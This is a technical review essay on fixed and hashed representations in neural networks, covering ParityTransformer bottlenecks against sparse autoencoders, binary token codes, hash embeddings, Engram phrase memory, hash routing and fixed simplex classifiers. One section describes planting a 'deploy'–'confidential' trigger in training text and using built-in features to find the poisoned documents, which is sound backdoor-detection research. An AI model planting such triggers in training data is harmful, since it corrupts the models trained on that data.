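The ParityTransformer's encoder reads along the same fixed vectors that its decoder writes, so the model stores only the two running statistics for each feature. This is stricter than an SAE with a frozen decoder, but the network avoids the usual weakness of frozen features because trainable layers still produce the vector that the encoder reads.

If the normalisation uses a single scale, placing the first-level features along the coordinate axes does not affect what the network can compute, since a rotation could move the whole dictionary off the axes. The angles between directions do matter, because the bottleneck ranks features by inner products. The parent–child links also matter, because they rule out most combinations of active features.

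The guarantee that nothing bypasses the dictionary covers only the MLPs. The residual stream continues around the bottleneck and attention takes all of it as input, so information that the dictionary can't express may still reach the output through attention. Mack and colleagues also tried placing bottlenecks before attention, which gave a similar loss but features that looked less interpretable.

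### Training cost

Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformers of two sizes on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared them with dense models, meaning ordinary transformers without the bottleneck, that they had trained to within about 1% of the same loss:

| Model | Training tokens | Loss | Perplexity on the Pile | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 1.3 billion parameters, two levels | 20 billion | 2.808 | 17.65 | 38.5% | 31.1% |
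| The same with auxiliary losses | 20 billion | 2.842 | 18.56 | 37.6% | 26.4% |
| Dense, 1.3 billion | 3.0 billion | 2.828 | 18.23 | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| Parity, 203 million, three levels | 20 billion | 3.133 | 25.89 | 36.0% | 23.3% |
| Parity, 203 million, two levels | 20 billion | 3.158 | 24.57 | 35.0% | 21.9% |
| Dense, 205 million | 2.13 billion | 3.135 | 26.43 | 34.6% | 22.9% |

(The Pile is a large collection of varied text, on which lower perplexity is better. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a plausible ending, and LAMBADA whether it can predict the last word of a passage.)

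Mack and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck imposes no obvious ceiling on capability. That seems too strong, because they matched the losses by training the dense models on only a seventh to a ninth of the data. The comparison shows how much extra training the bottleneck requires at these losses, but not whether a ParityTransformer could ever match a dense model trained on all 20 billion tokens.

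The two-level bottleneck also slowed training per token, by a factor of 1.22 in the large model and 1.47 in the small one. Multiplying these by the token ratios of 6.7 and 9.4 gives 8.2 and 13.8, apparently the source of the estimate of 8 to 14 times the dense model's training time. Mack and colleagues give the whole range for the 1.3-billion-parameter scale, but the upper figure matches the small model.

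The ratio for the small model may be too low. Dense training usually ends with a period of falling learning rates, during which the loss drops quickly. Mack and colleagues planned the first large dense run for 26 billion tokens but stopped it at 6.82 billion, before the learning rate had started to fall. When they planned a run for 3 billion tokens and let it finish, it reached the target loss in less than half as many tokens. They stopped the small dense model at 2.13 billion of a planned 10 billion tokens and don't report a similar rerun. A better schedule would probably have reduced the small model's token count too.

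The absolute costs are modest. Training took about $640 worth of GPU time for a large ParityTransformer and $128 for a small one. The bottleneck is also much faster than a learned one that scores every feature:

| Model | Slowdown with parity bottleneck | Slowdown with learned bottleneck | Total parameters with learned bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, two levels | 1.47 times | 4.62 times | 1.0 billion |
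| Small, three levels | 2.06 times | 16.4 times | 3.4 billion |
| Large, two levels | 1.22 times | 3.15 times | 4.5 billion |
| Large, three levels | 1.55 times | Out of memory | 14.2 billion |

The last case ran out of memory because each GPU held a full copy of the model. Mack and colleagues didn't try splitting the model across several GPUs.

### Compared with weight-sparse transformers

Mack and colleagues describe the ParityTransformer as a practical middle ground between SAEs and weight-sparse transformers, whose weights are mostly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models on Python code by keeping only the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. On 20 simple tasks, the smallest circuits that could perform each task were about 16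 times smaller than those in dense models with similar loss. One of these circuits uses 12 nodes and nine connections to predict whether a string ends with a single or a double quotation mark.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as equally capable dense ones, both to train and to run. The ParityTransformer uses most of its extra compute in training. If its slowdown in use is similar to its slowdown per training token, it should take only one to two times as long to run as a dense model of the same size and loss.

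The parity bottleneck takes less compute than weight sparsity, but it explains less. Weight sparsity simplifies the connections between units, so a researcher can sometimes follow a computation from input to output. The parity bottleneck identifies the features that enter an MLP, but the MLP's weights remain dense, and a researcher still has to work out how those weights combine the features. A forum post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates Gao and colleagues' main results but presents evidence that the small circuits extracted from weight-sparse models don't reflect what the models compute. Gao and colleagues also report difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

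### Probing, readability and absorption

For most of their interpretability tests, Mack and colleagues used the large model trained with two auxiliary losses. One rewards features whose strength varies a lot between the tokens on which they fire. The other penalises the difference between the bottleneck's input and output. In pilot runs, the first improved probing scores and the second improved automatic interpretability scores. The results below therefore don't show what the bottleneck achieves by itself.

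They compared its features with those of SAEs trained on the dense model, using a standard set of tests called SAEBench. One was a Matryoshka SAE, introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, and each has to reconstruct the input without using the larger ones, which encourages the smallest to learn general concepts.

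| Test at layer 12 | Parity bottleneck | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (higher is better) | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| Automatic interpretability (higher is better) | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.807 | 0.180 |

The probing scores are close, but the parity features are clearly harder to describe than those of either SAE. Their low interpretability score isn't decisive, since automatic scores can be high even for random networks, but it weakens the idea that any nearly orthogonal dictionary will give equally readable features.

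The large difference is in absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for "animal" and another for "dog". It can represent a text about dogs with one fewer active feature by including part of the animal direction in the dog direction and leaving "animal" off. Anyone who used the "animal" feature to find texts about animals would then miss the ones about dogs. *A is for Absorption* (2024) traces this behaviour to hierarchies among features and reports it in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones.

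In the parity dictionary, the "dog" direction can't contain much of the "animal" direction, because no two directions in the large model overlap by more than 0.045. The near-zero score is probably due in part to these fixed angles and needn't mean that the features fire more reliably. The network could still leave "animal" off for dogs and have the next MLP read "animal" from a long list of individual species. Measuring how much of the "animal" direction is in the "dog" direction wouldn't detect that. A more informative test would check whether general features fire on all the examples they should.

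### Editing and steering

Causal tests should favour the ParityTransformer, since its MLPs have to use the features that researchers edit. Mack and colleagues tried to change the model's answer on three tasks by editing as few features as possible. The tasks were to name the recipient when one person gives something to another, to supply a pronoun after an occupation, as in "The nurse said that", and to give a plausible end date for a war that began in a given year. At each step, they chose the edit that brought the activation closest to the activation from a prompt with the desired answer.

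The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than four types of SAE on all three tasks, although its lead was smaller on the recipient task, which depends mostly on attention. But the way edits are counted favours it. Replacing one active feature with another counts as one edit in the parity bottleneck but two in an SAE, where one feature is switched off and another on. This could matter a great deal because the budgets were only one, two and four edits.

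The choice of layers may matter even more. Mack and colleagues chose which layers to edit by swapping activations at every token and measuring each layer's influence, but they then edited activations only at the final token. For the dense model, this method selected layer 1 on the pronoun and date tasks. That early in the network, the information about the occupation or the year is probably still mostly at its own token, so edits at the final token might do little however good the SAE is. In the ParityTransformer, they edited layers 6 and 10, after attention had had more chances to move the information. The date task also had only 17 to 23 usable prompt pairs per run, so a single pair changed the success rate by about five percentage points.

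The parity features did worse on two other SAEBench scores, which test whether features allow one property to be changed without affecting others. They scored 0.060 and 0.001, against 0.175 and 0.080 for the TopK SAE and 0.398 and 0.275 for the Matryoshka SAE. Mack and colleagues give these scores little weight because SAEBench doesn't recommend the tests for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, where they are very noisy. Discounting the scores is reasonable, but given the problems above, it leaves little evidence that the parity features are better for editing.

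They also tried to steer the models towards 100 topics, such as religion, space and war. For each topic, they found the features whose strength differed most between texts with and without it, and boosted those features while the model continued the opening of a news story. Another language model rated the text from 0 to 2 on how much the topic came through and on fluency. The ParityTransformer reached a topic score of about 0.23, compared with about 0.18 for the dense model with an SAE, and its text lost less fluency as steering became stronger. Both topic scores are low, since 0.5 on this scale means only very subtle hints of the topic.

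Mack and colleagues also steered the ParityTransformer at many layers but the dense model at only one, because each worked best that way. They suggest that later bottlenecks discard the parts of a steering change that don't match any active feature, so small changes can add up without making the text incoherent. This is plausible, but the advantage would come from having a bottleneck in every layer, and learned bottlenecks would offer it too.

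### Finding planted training documents

A model's built-in features can also serve as an index of its training data. Mack and colleagues inserted the word "deploy" followed by "confidential" at 1,024 places in the training text and fine-tuned small ParityTransformers on it. The model trained on 20 billion tokens learned the link perfectly. They then mixed 100 of the altered documents with 12,800 clean ones and searched for the documents whose features most resembled those of a prompt containing "deploy".

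The search found altered documents more often for these prompts than for ordinary ones, but its precision remained low. (Altered documents made up about 0.78% of the collection, not 0.078% as Mack and colleagues state.) The built-in features did about as well as SAEs trained separately for all 12 layers, and particularly well at layer 10. They generally did better in the model trained on 20 billion tokens than in the one trained on 10 billion. Using them also avoids training 12 separate SAEs, which in this experiment even had altered documents in their training batches.

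### Sparsity, hierarchy and fixed directions

The ParityTransformer differs from a dense model in at least three ways that could make it less efficient to train. Only a few features can be active, they have to follow the hierarchy, and their directions are fixed.

The best evidence on sparsity alone comes from *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), which trained 35 five-layer models on short children's stories, varying the MLP width and the limit on the number of active neurons. Each neuron adds a learned vector to the residual stream, so the output of an MLP is a sparse sum over a learned dictionary. The main model allowed 8 of 8,192 neurons per layer to fire. To reach the same loss as a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer, it needed eight times the width but no more training tokens.

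Across the whole set, the loss followed the approximate formula

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the MLP's width relative to the 256-dimensional stream and K is the number of active neurons. According to this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times wider compensates for it. Sparsity also made the neurons much easier to interpret. The main model scored 0.866 on an automatic test where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.605 for the dense model of equal loss and 0.667 for a dense model of equal width.

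These results support the part of Mack and colleagues' hypothesis that attributes interpretability to sparsity, but they also show that interpretability doesn't require fixed directions. Another result favours bottlenecks of either kind over SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues gave an SAE the correct number of features and sparsity, and trained it on the output of one layer. The cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest SAE direction averaged only 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Building the dictionary into the network makes this kind of recovery unnecessary.

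The drop in performance from sparsity in these small models can't safely be subtracted from the ParityTransformer's drop, because Korznikov and colleagues limited the neurons inside the MLP, whereas Mack and colleagues limit the MLP's input. The codebook results are no easier to apply to the ParityTransformer, because each code was either on or off, with no variable strength, and the networks had already been trained without codes.

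How much the hierarchy hurts performance is unknown. The effect could be substantial, since a two-level model must use 16 of its 48 slots for coordinate axes and can fill the other 32 only with children of those axes. The three-level model reached a slightly lower loss than the two-level one (3.133 against 3.158), but it also had four times as many features and more than twice as many active ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra level.

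No experiment isolates the effect of the fixed directions on learning either. Mack and colleagues measured how fast the learned bottlenecks run but report no losses for them. If sparsity and the hierarchy don't themselves help the network learn, the fixed directions could account for anything from none to all of the large model's token overhead of 6.7 times.

They also did not compare different fixed dictionaries, so the claim that *any* nearly orthogonal dictionary would work remains untested. Replacing the algebraic matrix M with a random one would be an easy test, because it would change neither the speed nor the memory required. For the large two-level model, this would raise the coherence from at most 0.045 to about 0.10, but if the claim is right, the features should be just as interpretable.

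No other research group appears to have published a replication or critique of the ParityTransformer yet. The most useful follow-up would be to train two small models with 32,768 features and no hierarchy that differ only in whether their feature directions are fixed or learned. Comparing them would show how much fixing the directions degrades the model, and comparing the fixed-direction model with the existing two-level model would show how much the hierarchy degrades it. At the speed Mack and colleagues measured for the learned bottleneck, training the learned-direction model on 20 billion tokens would take about 18 hours on their four GPUs.

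## Fixed and hashed codes for input tokens

The effect of fixed directions is easier to isolate at a network's input than in its hidden layers. A language model normally starts by looking up each token in a learned table with one row per token, and a designer can replace that table without changing the rest of the model.

### A 16-bit code for every token

*Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, 2026) replaced the table with each token's number written in binary. The vocabulary had 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens, so 16 bits were just enough to give every token its own code. Token 37, for example, became 0000000000100101. Bochkov repeated the 16 bits 64 times to fill the 1,024 dimensions of the residual stream. The output layer kept its own full-size trainable matrix.

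By the standards of the parity code, this is a poor dictionary. Two codes typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, because each has about eight 1s and they share about four. In the worst case the cosine is 0.97. The codes also occupy very little of the stream, because every input is a sum of the same 16 patterns:

x = b₀r₀ + b₁r₁ + … + b₁₅r₁₅

Here bⱼ is bit j of the token's number, and rⱼ has a 1 wherever that bit repeats and a 0 everywhere else. All 65,536 inputs therefore lie in a 16-dimensional subspace, while the rows of a learned table can span all 1,024 dimensions. No invertible matrix can turn the fixed codes into a table that spans more than 16 dimensions, so fixing the codes constrains the model rather than just relabelling its inputs. A linear layer W applied directly to the inputs can learn only 16 vectors, Wr₀ to Wr₁₅, and its output for each token is a sum of some of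 them. Its output for token 3 (binary 11) always equals the sum of its outputs for tokens 1 and 2, even if the three tokens are unrelated.

A nonlinear layer can escape this limit. Suppose a ReLU neuron reads one copy of the code, with a weight of +1 on the three bits that are 1 in token 37, a weight of −1 on the other thirteen, and a bias of −2. Token 37 gives 3 − 2 = 1. Every other code lacks one of the three 1s or has an extra one, so it gives at most 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron stays off. The neuron can therefore write any vector for token 37 without affecting other tokens. With one such neuron per token, a layer could rebuild any learned table exactly. Normalising the input first changes the threshold but not the argument. Real layers have far fewer neurons than the vocabulary has tokens, so tokens have to share neurons, but the layers' outputs can still use every dimension of the stream.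 Attention adds further variety by mixing in the context.

### Results at two sizes

Bochkov first compared models with 32 layers and about half a billion parameters, training each type three times. The later study, *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, used a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and a 2,048-dimensional stream, and trained each of five larger models once. The recoded versions scramble the bits with a fixed, reversible rule. The perplexities are averages over the three runs, and the benchmark scores come from single models.

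| Input | Trainable parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, learned table | 537 million | 17.1 billion | 2.44 | 31.32% | 22.38% |
| Small, binary code | 470 million | 17.1 billion | 2.36 | 32.32% | 21.23% |
| Small, recoded | 470 million | 16.3 billion | 2.39 | 31.80% | 21.99% |
| Large, learned table | 1.81 billion | 100 billion | – | 57.79% | 47.72% |
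| Large, binary code | 1.71 billion | 100 billion | – | 52.40% | 42.75% |
| Large, recoded | 1.71 billion | 100 billion | – | 51.44% | 42.29% |
| Large, binary code and an extra layer | 1.78 billion | 100 billion | – | 52.85% | 42.85% |
| Large, rescaled binary code | 1.71 billion | 100 billion | – | 53.34% | 44.52% |

In the small study, fixed codes reduced mean perplexity by about 3%, but runs of the same type differed by nearly 5%. The benchmark results were also mixed, which suggests a rough tie. In the large study, the learned table scored 5.4 percentage points higher than the plain binary code on HellaSwag and 5.0 points higher on LAMBADA.

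More training didn't help the fixed codes catch up. The learned table's lead, in percentage points, grew between the two checkpoints:

| Benchmark and code | After 48 billion tokens | After 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, binary code | 4.77 | 5.39 |
| HellaSwag, rescaled code | 4.34 | 4.45 |
| LAMBADA, binary code | 3.28 | 4.97 |
| LAMBADA, rescaled code | 1.47 | 3.20 |

The gap's growth on HellaSwag is about the size of the sampling error in a single score, so it may be noise. On LAMBADA, the binary-code model's perplexity was about 1.4 times the learned model's at both checkpoints, which suggests a steady gap more than a widening one. Even a steady gap amounts to a lot of training. The model with the learned table scored 54.24% on HellaSwag and 43.35% on LAMBADA after 48 billion tokens, higher than the binary-code model's scores after 100 billion.

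It isn't clear why the small study found a tie. The small models trained for only about 5,200 optimizer steps, compared with 381,000 for the large ones. A learned row changes only in response to its own token, while every token helps train the weights that read the 16 bits, so short training may favour the fixed code. The studies also used different vocabularies, data and architectures, any of which could matter.

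### Scale, parameters and the missing controls

Part of the large gap came from the length of the input vectors. A code with eight 1s, repeated 128 times, has a length of 32, while a row of the learned table has a length of about 0.9 at the start of training. Because each block adds its output to the stream, a very long input makes the early blocks' additions relatively small. Rescaling every code to the learned table's starting length recovered 1.8 of the 5.0 points lost on LAMBADA and 0.9 of the 5.4 lost on HellaSwag, without adding parameters. Rescaling also gave all tokens' codes the same length, so the improvement could come from either the shorter vectors or their equal lengths.

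The benefit wasn't universal. On Wikipedia text, the rescaled model's perplexity per word fell only from 20.36 to 20.17 over the second half of training, while that of the model with an extra layer fell from 20.71 to 18.69. Each model was trained only once, so this could be random variation between runs.

The fixed-code models are also smaller, but parameter count doesn't explain most of the gap in performance. Removing the table saved 67 million parameters in the small study (12.5%) and 101 million in the large one (5.6%). The extra layer in the large study uses two thirds of the saving and brings the model within 2% of the learned model's size. It raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 61.5% to 63.5%, but it recovered only 0.45 points on HellaSwag and 0.1 on LAMBADA. This comparison somewhat favors the fixed code, because a 25th layer adds computation for every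 token, while a table lookup adds almost none.

A more likely explanation is that a table gives each token its own place to store information, which an extra layer can't easily replace. This would fit the poor memorisation of random transformers. But the large study doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the binary code also limits the inputs to 16 dimensions. One could separate the two effects by training a table with only 16 numbers per token, or by freezing a table of full-width random vectors. Bochkov suggested both experiments but ran neither. The frozen random table would probably close some of the gap, since linear layers could then respond to tokens much more independently.

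The choice of code seems to matter less than its scale. Scrambling the bits changes which tokens share them, but it lowered the score by only 1.0 points on HellaSwag and 0.5 on LAMBADA, and the model with scrambled codes scored slightly higher on some other tests.

At 32 bits per number, the large model's learned table takes 384 MiB, while the unrepeated codes take 3 MiB. However, many models also use their output matrix as the input table, so a fixed input code would save no storage in those models.

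### Sharing learned vectors by hashing

A hash function can instead fix which tokens share a vector and leave the vector to training. The simplest version assigns every token to one of B buckets, each with a learned vector, much as signed feature hashing assigns features to coordinates. Tokens in the same bucket have the same input vector, so the network can distinguish them only by context.

Svenstrup, Hansen and Winther (2017), in *Hash Embeddings for Efficient Word Representations*, reduced this problem with several hash functions. With two, the vector for token w is

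e(w) = p₁(w) E[h₁(w)] + p₂(w) E[h₂(w)]

Two fixed hash functions, h₁ and h₂, each map a token w to a row of a shared table E. Training sets the rows of E and each token's two weights, p₁(w) and p₂(w).

Suppose there are 100 million tokens and a million rows. With one hash function, about 100 tokens share each row, so almost every token collides completely with others. With two, there are a million times a million possible pairs of rows, and the chance that a given token shares its exact pair with another is about 10⁸/10¹², or 1 in 10,000. Partial collisions remain common, since about 400 other tokens use at least one of the same rows. The learned weights reduce the effect of both kinds of collision. A token that doesn't matter for the task can have weights near zero, so it has little effect on the rows it shares, and different weights can distinguish two tokens that have the same pair of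 rows.

Svenstrup and colleagues tested hash embeddings on seven text classification tasks, such as rating reviews, using pairs of neighbouring words as tokens. An ordinary hashed table had ten million rows of 20 numbers, or 200 million parameters. Hash embeddings used a million such rows and ten million pairs of weights, or 40 million parameters. They matched or beat the ordinary table on six tasks and were 0.1 percentage points behind on the seventh. In a version with a dictionary of phrases, the largest weights went to phrases such as "What a joke" and "not a good experience", and some of the smallest went to fragments such as "and that table".

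### MultiHashFormer

Unlike a classifier, a language model has to output tokens as well as take them as input. If it predicts a bucket that holds several tokens, the bucket alone doesn't determine which one to output. *MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) solves this by giving each token a unique list of three or four bucket numbers. For example, "cat" might be 12, 40, 56 and "map" 99, 40, 3. If two tokens receive the same list, the procedure changes the last hash function's seed for one of them until it finds an unused list.

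With several hash functions, two tokens are extremely unlikely to share all their buckets. With one function and 16,384 buckets, about 86% of 32,000 tokens would share a bucket with another token. With two functions, only about two pairs of tokens would be expected to share both buckets. Four functions give about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible lists of buckets. Each bucket has a learned vector, and a small trained gate sets the weights for adding a token's vectors together. At the output, the network predicts the next token's bucket numbers one after another.

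Xue and colleagues compared this method with ordinary transformers at three sizes. At one billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, a version with three hash functions and 10,240 buckets per function had as many embedding parameters as the ordinary table. It scored higher on eight of ten tests, including LAMBADA (35.8% against 30.4%) and HellaSwag (40.5% against 39.0%). At 100 million parameters, the results were mixed.

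At three billion parameters, a model with four hash functions and 16,384 buckets each scored 37.3% on LAMBADA, against 28.6% for the ordinary model. That gap is less impressive because the ordinary model scored lower on LAMBADA at three billion parameters than at one billion. The larger ordinary model may have been poorly tuned or had an unlucky run, and there was only one run of each model. The hashed model also had 138 million embedding parameters, against 65 million for the ordinary table.

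Replacing the lists with a single bucket number cut LAMBADA accuracy from 30.9% to 14.3% with 16,384 buckets, and from 30.3% to 4.3% with 4,096. Xue and colleagues take this as evidence that collisions badly damage a language model. Much of the damage probably happened at the output, where tokens in the same bucket always receive equal probability, so the test is weaker evidence of how collisions at the input affect a network.

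They also tried hash functions that tend to put similarly spelled tokens in the same bucket. LAMBADA accuracy stayed between 30.6% and 31.4% whether none, some or all of the functions did this. Like Bochkov's recoding experiments, this result suggests that a random assignment is good enough if the rest of the network can learn to interpret it.

New tokens can be added without new parameters, because each needs only an unused list. When Xue and colleagues added 15,000 tokens for Arabic, Chinese and Hindi and continued training, the hashed models did better than the ordinary ones on 12 of 22 tests at one billion parameters and on 13 at three billion. The results were close to even, but the ordinary models needed about 31 million extra parameters for the new tokens.

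### Engram and tables of phrases

Hashing is most useful where a complete table is impossible. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion pairs and a million billion triples, far too many to give each its own row. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram, a hashed memory for short phrases developed largely at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

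At each position, Engram takes the last two and last three tokens, after merging variants such as "Apple" and "apple". Eight hash functions for each phrase length pick one row each from separate learned tables, and Engram joins all the rows into one memory vector e. Learned matrices then turn e into a key k and a value v. The key determines how far a gate opens, given the current stream vector h:

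α = σ(RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(k)/√d)

The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. After a small further processing step, the layer adds αv to the stream. The row addresses are fixed, but training sets the rows and the matrices, and through them the gate. If a row contains information from another phrase, the key should fit the context poorly, and the gate can stay nearly closed.

Cheng and colleagues started with a mixture-of-experts model of 26.7 billion parameters, removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer, and used the freed parameters for Engram. They also trained a version with a larger memory. All three models used the same number of active parameters per token and the same 262 billion training tokens.

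| Model | Total parameters | Loss | MMLU | TriviaQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 26.7 billion | 1.634 | 57.4% | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| With 5.7 billion in Engram | 26.7 billion | 1.622 | 60.4% | 50.7% | 55.9% |
| With 18.5 billion in Engram | 39.5 billion | 1.610 | 60.6% | 51.8% | 57.5% |

(MMLU covers many school and professional subjects, TriviaQA tests facts, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.)

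The gain was larger on reasoning than on facts, which is surprising for a lookup table. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table saves the early layers from assembling common phrases. An ordinary model may need about six layers to represent "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one particular person. In their comparison, the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without the table.

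When Engram was switched off after training, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 93% of its score on a reading comprehension test. The model had never trained without Engram, so part of the drop may come from removing it suddenly. Still, the difference between the two scores suggests that many facts were stored in Engram's hashed tables.

The memory has to be combined with learned computation. Smaller models performed best when Engram held about 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive on a typical token, and larger shares were worse. Removing the gate was among the most harmful changes tested. A single Engram layer also worked better in the second block than in the first, probably because the gate can then use context from one round of attention.

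These experiments compare a hashed memory with additional experts, so they don't test fixed addresses against learned ones. But with fixed addresses, unlike learned ones, a computer can fetch the rows from cheap main memory while the GPU is still working on the first block. As *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) points out, the addresses depend only on the input tokens, so retrieval needs no search through the table. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in main memory and lost at most 2.8% of the model's speed.

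Engram has since appeared in large released models. The model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 196 billion Engram parameters and 552 billion in the rest of the network. It also hashes four-token phrases, and each hash function has its own table of about 16 million rows. If the training text contained a billion different three-token phrases, about 60 of them would share each row. Nearly every phrase would then share each of its eight rows with others, but the chance that two given phrases share all eight is about 1 in 4 × 10⁵⁷.

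*NGM* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as another model with hashed phrase vectors and a gate. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek removed the small processing step after the gate, while a Qwen model kept it.

### Routing tokens to experts by hash

A hash function can also decide which part of a network processes a token. Mixtures of experts normally learn a router that chooses experts based on the token's current vector. Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, replaced the router with a fixed list that assigns every token in the vocabulary to one expert. The word "bank" goes to the same expert whether the text is about rivers or money, although the expert still receives a vector that reflects the context. Training still sets the experts' weights.

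On Reddit discussions, they compared this with Switch, a learned router that also picks one expert per token. An ordinary model with the same computation per token had a perplexity of 24.90.

| Experts | Learned routing | Hash routing |
|---|---|---|
| 64 in one layer | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| 128 in one layer | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| 16 in each of five layers | 23.00 | 23.21 |

Fixed routing did better than learned routing with many experts in one layer, and slightly worse with a few experts in each of several layers. Roller and colleagues suggest that the choice of expert matters more when there are few experts, while many different assignments work well when there are many. A fixed list also has the advantage of keeping each expert's tokens the same throughout training, whereas a learned router keeps changing them while the expert is still learning. A learned router also needs an extra loss term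 to avoid overusing a few experts.

The list could be almost arbitrary. A random one gave 23.22, nearly as good as one that balanced the experts' workloads (23.16). Grouping similar tokens under the same expert was worse, at 23.90, while separating them gave 23.17. Routing by position in the text, which carries almost no information about the content, gave 25.07 and lost all the benefit of having experts. So the hash needs an informative input, but it doesn't need to account for similarity between tokens.

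*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a much larger model that uses hash routing in its first several blocks, where earlier DeepSeek models had ordinary MLPs, and learned routing elsewhere. Roller and colleagues had instead got their best results from later blocks, though even their worst position was about as good as Switch. DeepSeek seems to have dropped hash routing within months, since its report on V4.1-Flash describes every feed-forward layer as a standard mixture of experts. The report doesn't give a reason, but the newer model also processes images, and an image patch has no token number to hash.

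## Fixed codes for outputs and codebooks

A classifier's last layer has one direction wₖ for each class. The classifier takes the inner product of the last hidden vector h with each direction, adds a bias, and picks the class with the highest score. In a hidden layer with a fixed dictionary, training still determines which feature takes which direction, whereas at the output the assignment is set by the labels. If a designer freezes w₇ as the direction for "dog", the earlier layers have to learn to produce hidden vectors for dogs that score highest with w₇. In the simplest case, this constrains the network less than it seems to, because training would have arranged the directions in the same shape anyway.

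### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image network on seven datasets with equally many examples per class. They kept training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The activations of each class shrank towards their mean. The class means, measured from their common average, approached equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, and the classifier's directions lined up with them.

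The resulting shape is a simplex. For K classes, its directions are the columns of

M = √(K/(K − 1)) (I − J/K)

where I is the identity matrix and J is a K × K matrix of ones. With K = 4, the first two columns are (0.87, −0.29, −0.29, −0.29) and (−0.29, 0.87, −0.29, −0.29). Both have length one and their inner product is −⅓, an angle of about 109.5°. The four directions point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

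In general the cosine between two directions is −1/(K − 1), and no arrangement can push all the classes further apart. The squared length of a sum of K unit vectors is K plus K(K − 1) times their average cosine. It can't be negative, so the average cosine can't be below −1/(K − 1). (The simplex also meets the Welch bound for K directions in K − 1 dimensions.)

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) points out that if K vectors are centred on their average and have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1) whatever the individual angles are, because the vectors sum to zero. Only a small spread among the cosines is therefore evidence of a simplex. Papyan and colleagues did find that the individual angles became more equal.

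All simplexes for a given K have the same Gram matrix up to scale, so they differ only by a rotation or reflection and an overall scale. If training reaches a simplex anyway, fixing one in advance chooses only its orientation. Theory supports this in two simple settings. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) studies a model in which the last hidden activations can take any values and training minimises squared error. Rotating the label vectors rotates the best classifier weights in the same way and leaves the best activations unchanged.

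Sezer (2026), in *An Impossibility Result for ETF Target Geometry*, proves an exact equivalence for a linear readout that ridge regression fits to frozen features. Ordinary "one-hot" targets have a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Replacing them with simplex vectors turns each class score s into

K/(K − 1) · s − (sum of all scores)/(K − 1)

With four classes, scores of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 become 0.6, −0.07, −0.2 and −0.33. The order of the scores never changes, so the predictions stay the same.

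### Freezing the last layer

In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in deep networks by freezing the last layer as a simplex and training the earlier layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Accuracy matched that of networks with a learned last layer.

The 20.7% memory saving on ResNet18 that is often associated with the paper came from reducing the last hidden vector from 512 dimensions to ten. This shrinks the preceding layer of filters, which holds about a fifth of the network's weights. Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights in that experiment, including the classifier. Freezing the classifier would save almost no memory, because ten classes in 512 dimensions need only 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights.

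Freezing saves more when there are many classes. In *Fix your classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) froze last layers with random perpendicular directions before anyone had described neural collapse. With 1,000 classes, these directions nearly form a simplex, in which the cosine between any two directions would be −0.001 instead of 0. Hoffer et al. also scaled h to length one, which made the correct class's probability too low. Even if h lies exactly along the correct direction, the correct class scores 1 and the others score 0, so the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the correct class only e/(e + 999), or 0.27%. They solved this by multiplying all the scores by one learned number.

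| Network and dataset | Learned classifier | Fixed classifier | Share of weights fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 93.14% | 0.07% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.73% | 77.67% | 4.2% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% | 8.0% |
| DenseNet169, ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.0% | 11.8% |
| ShuffleNet, ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% | 52.6% |

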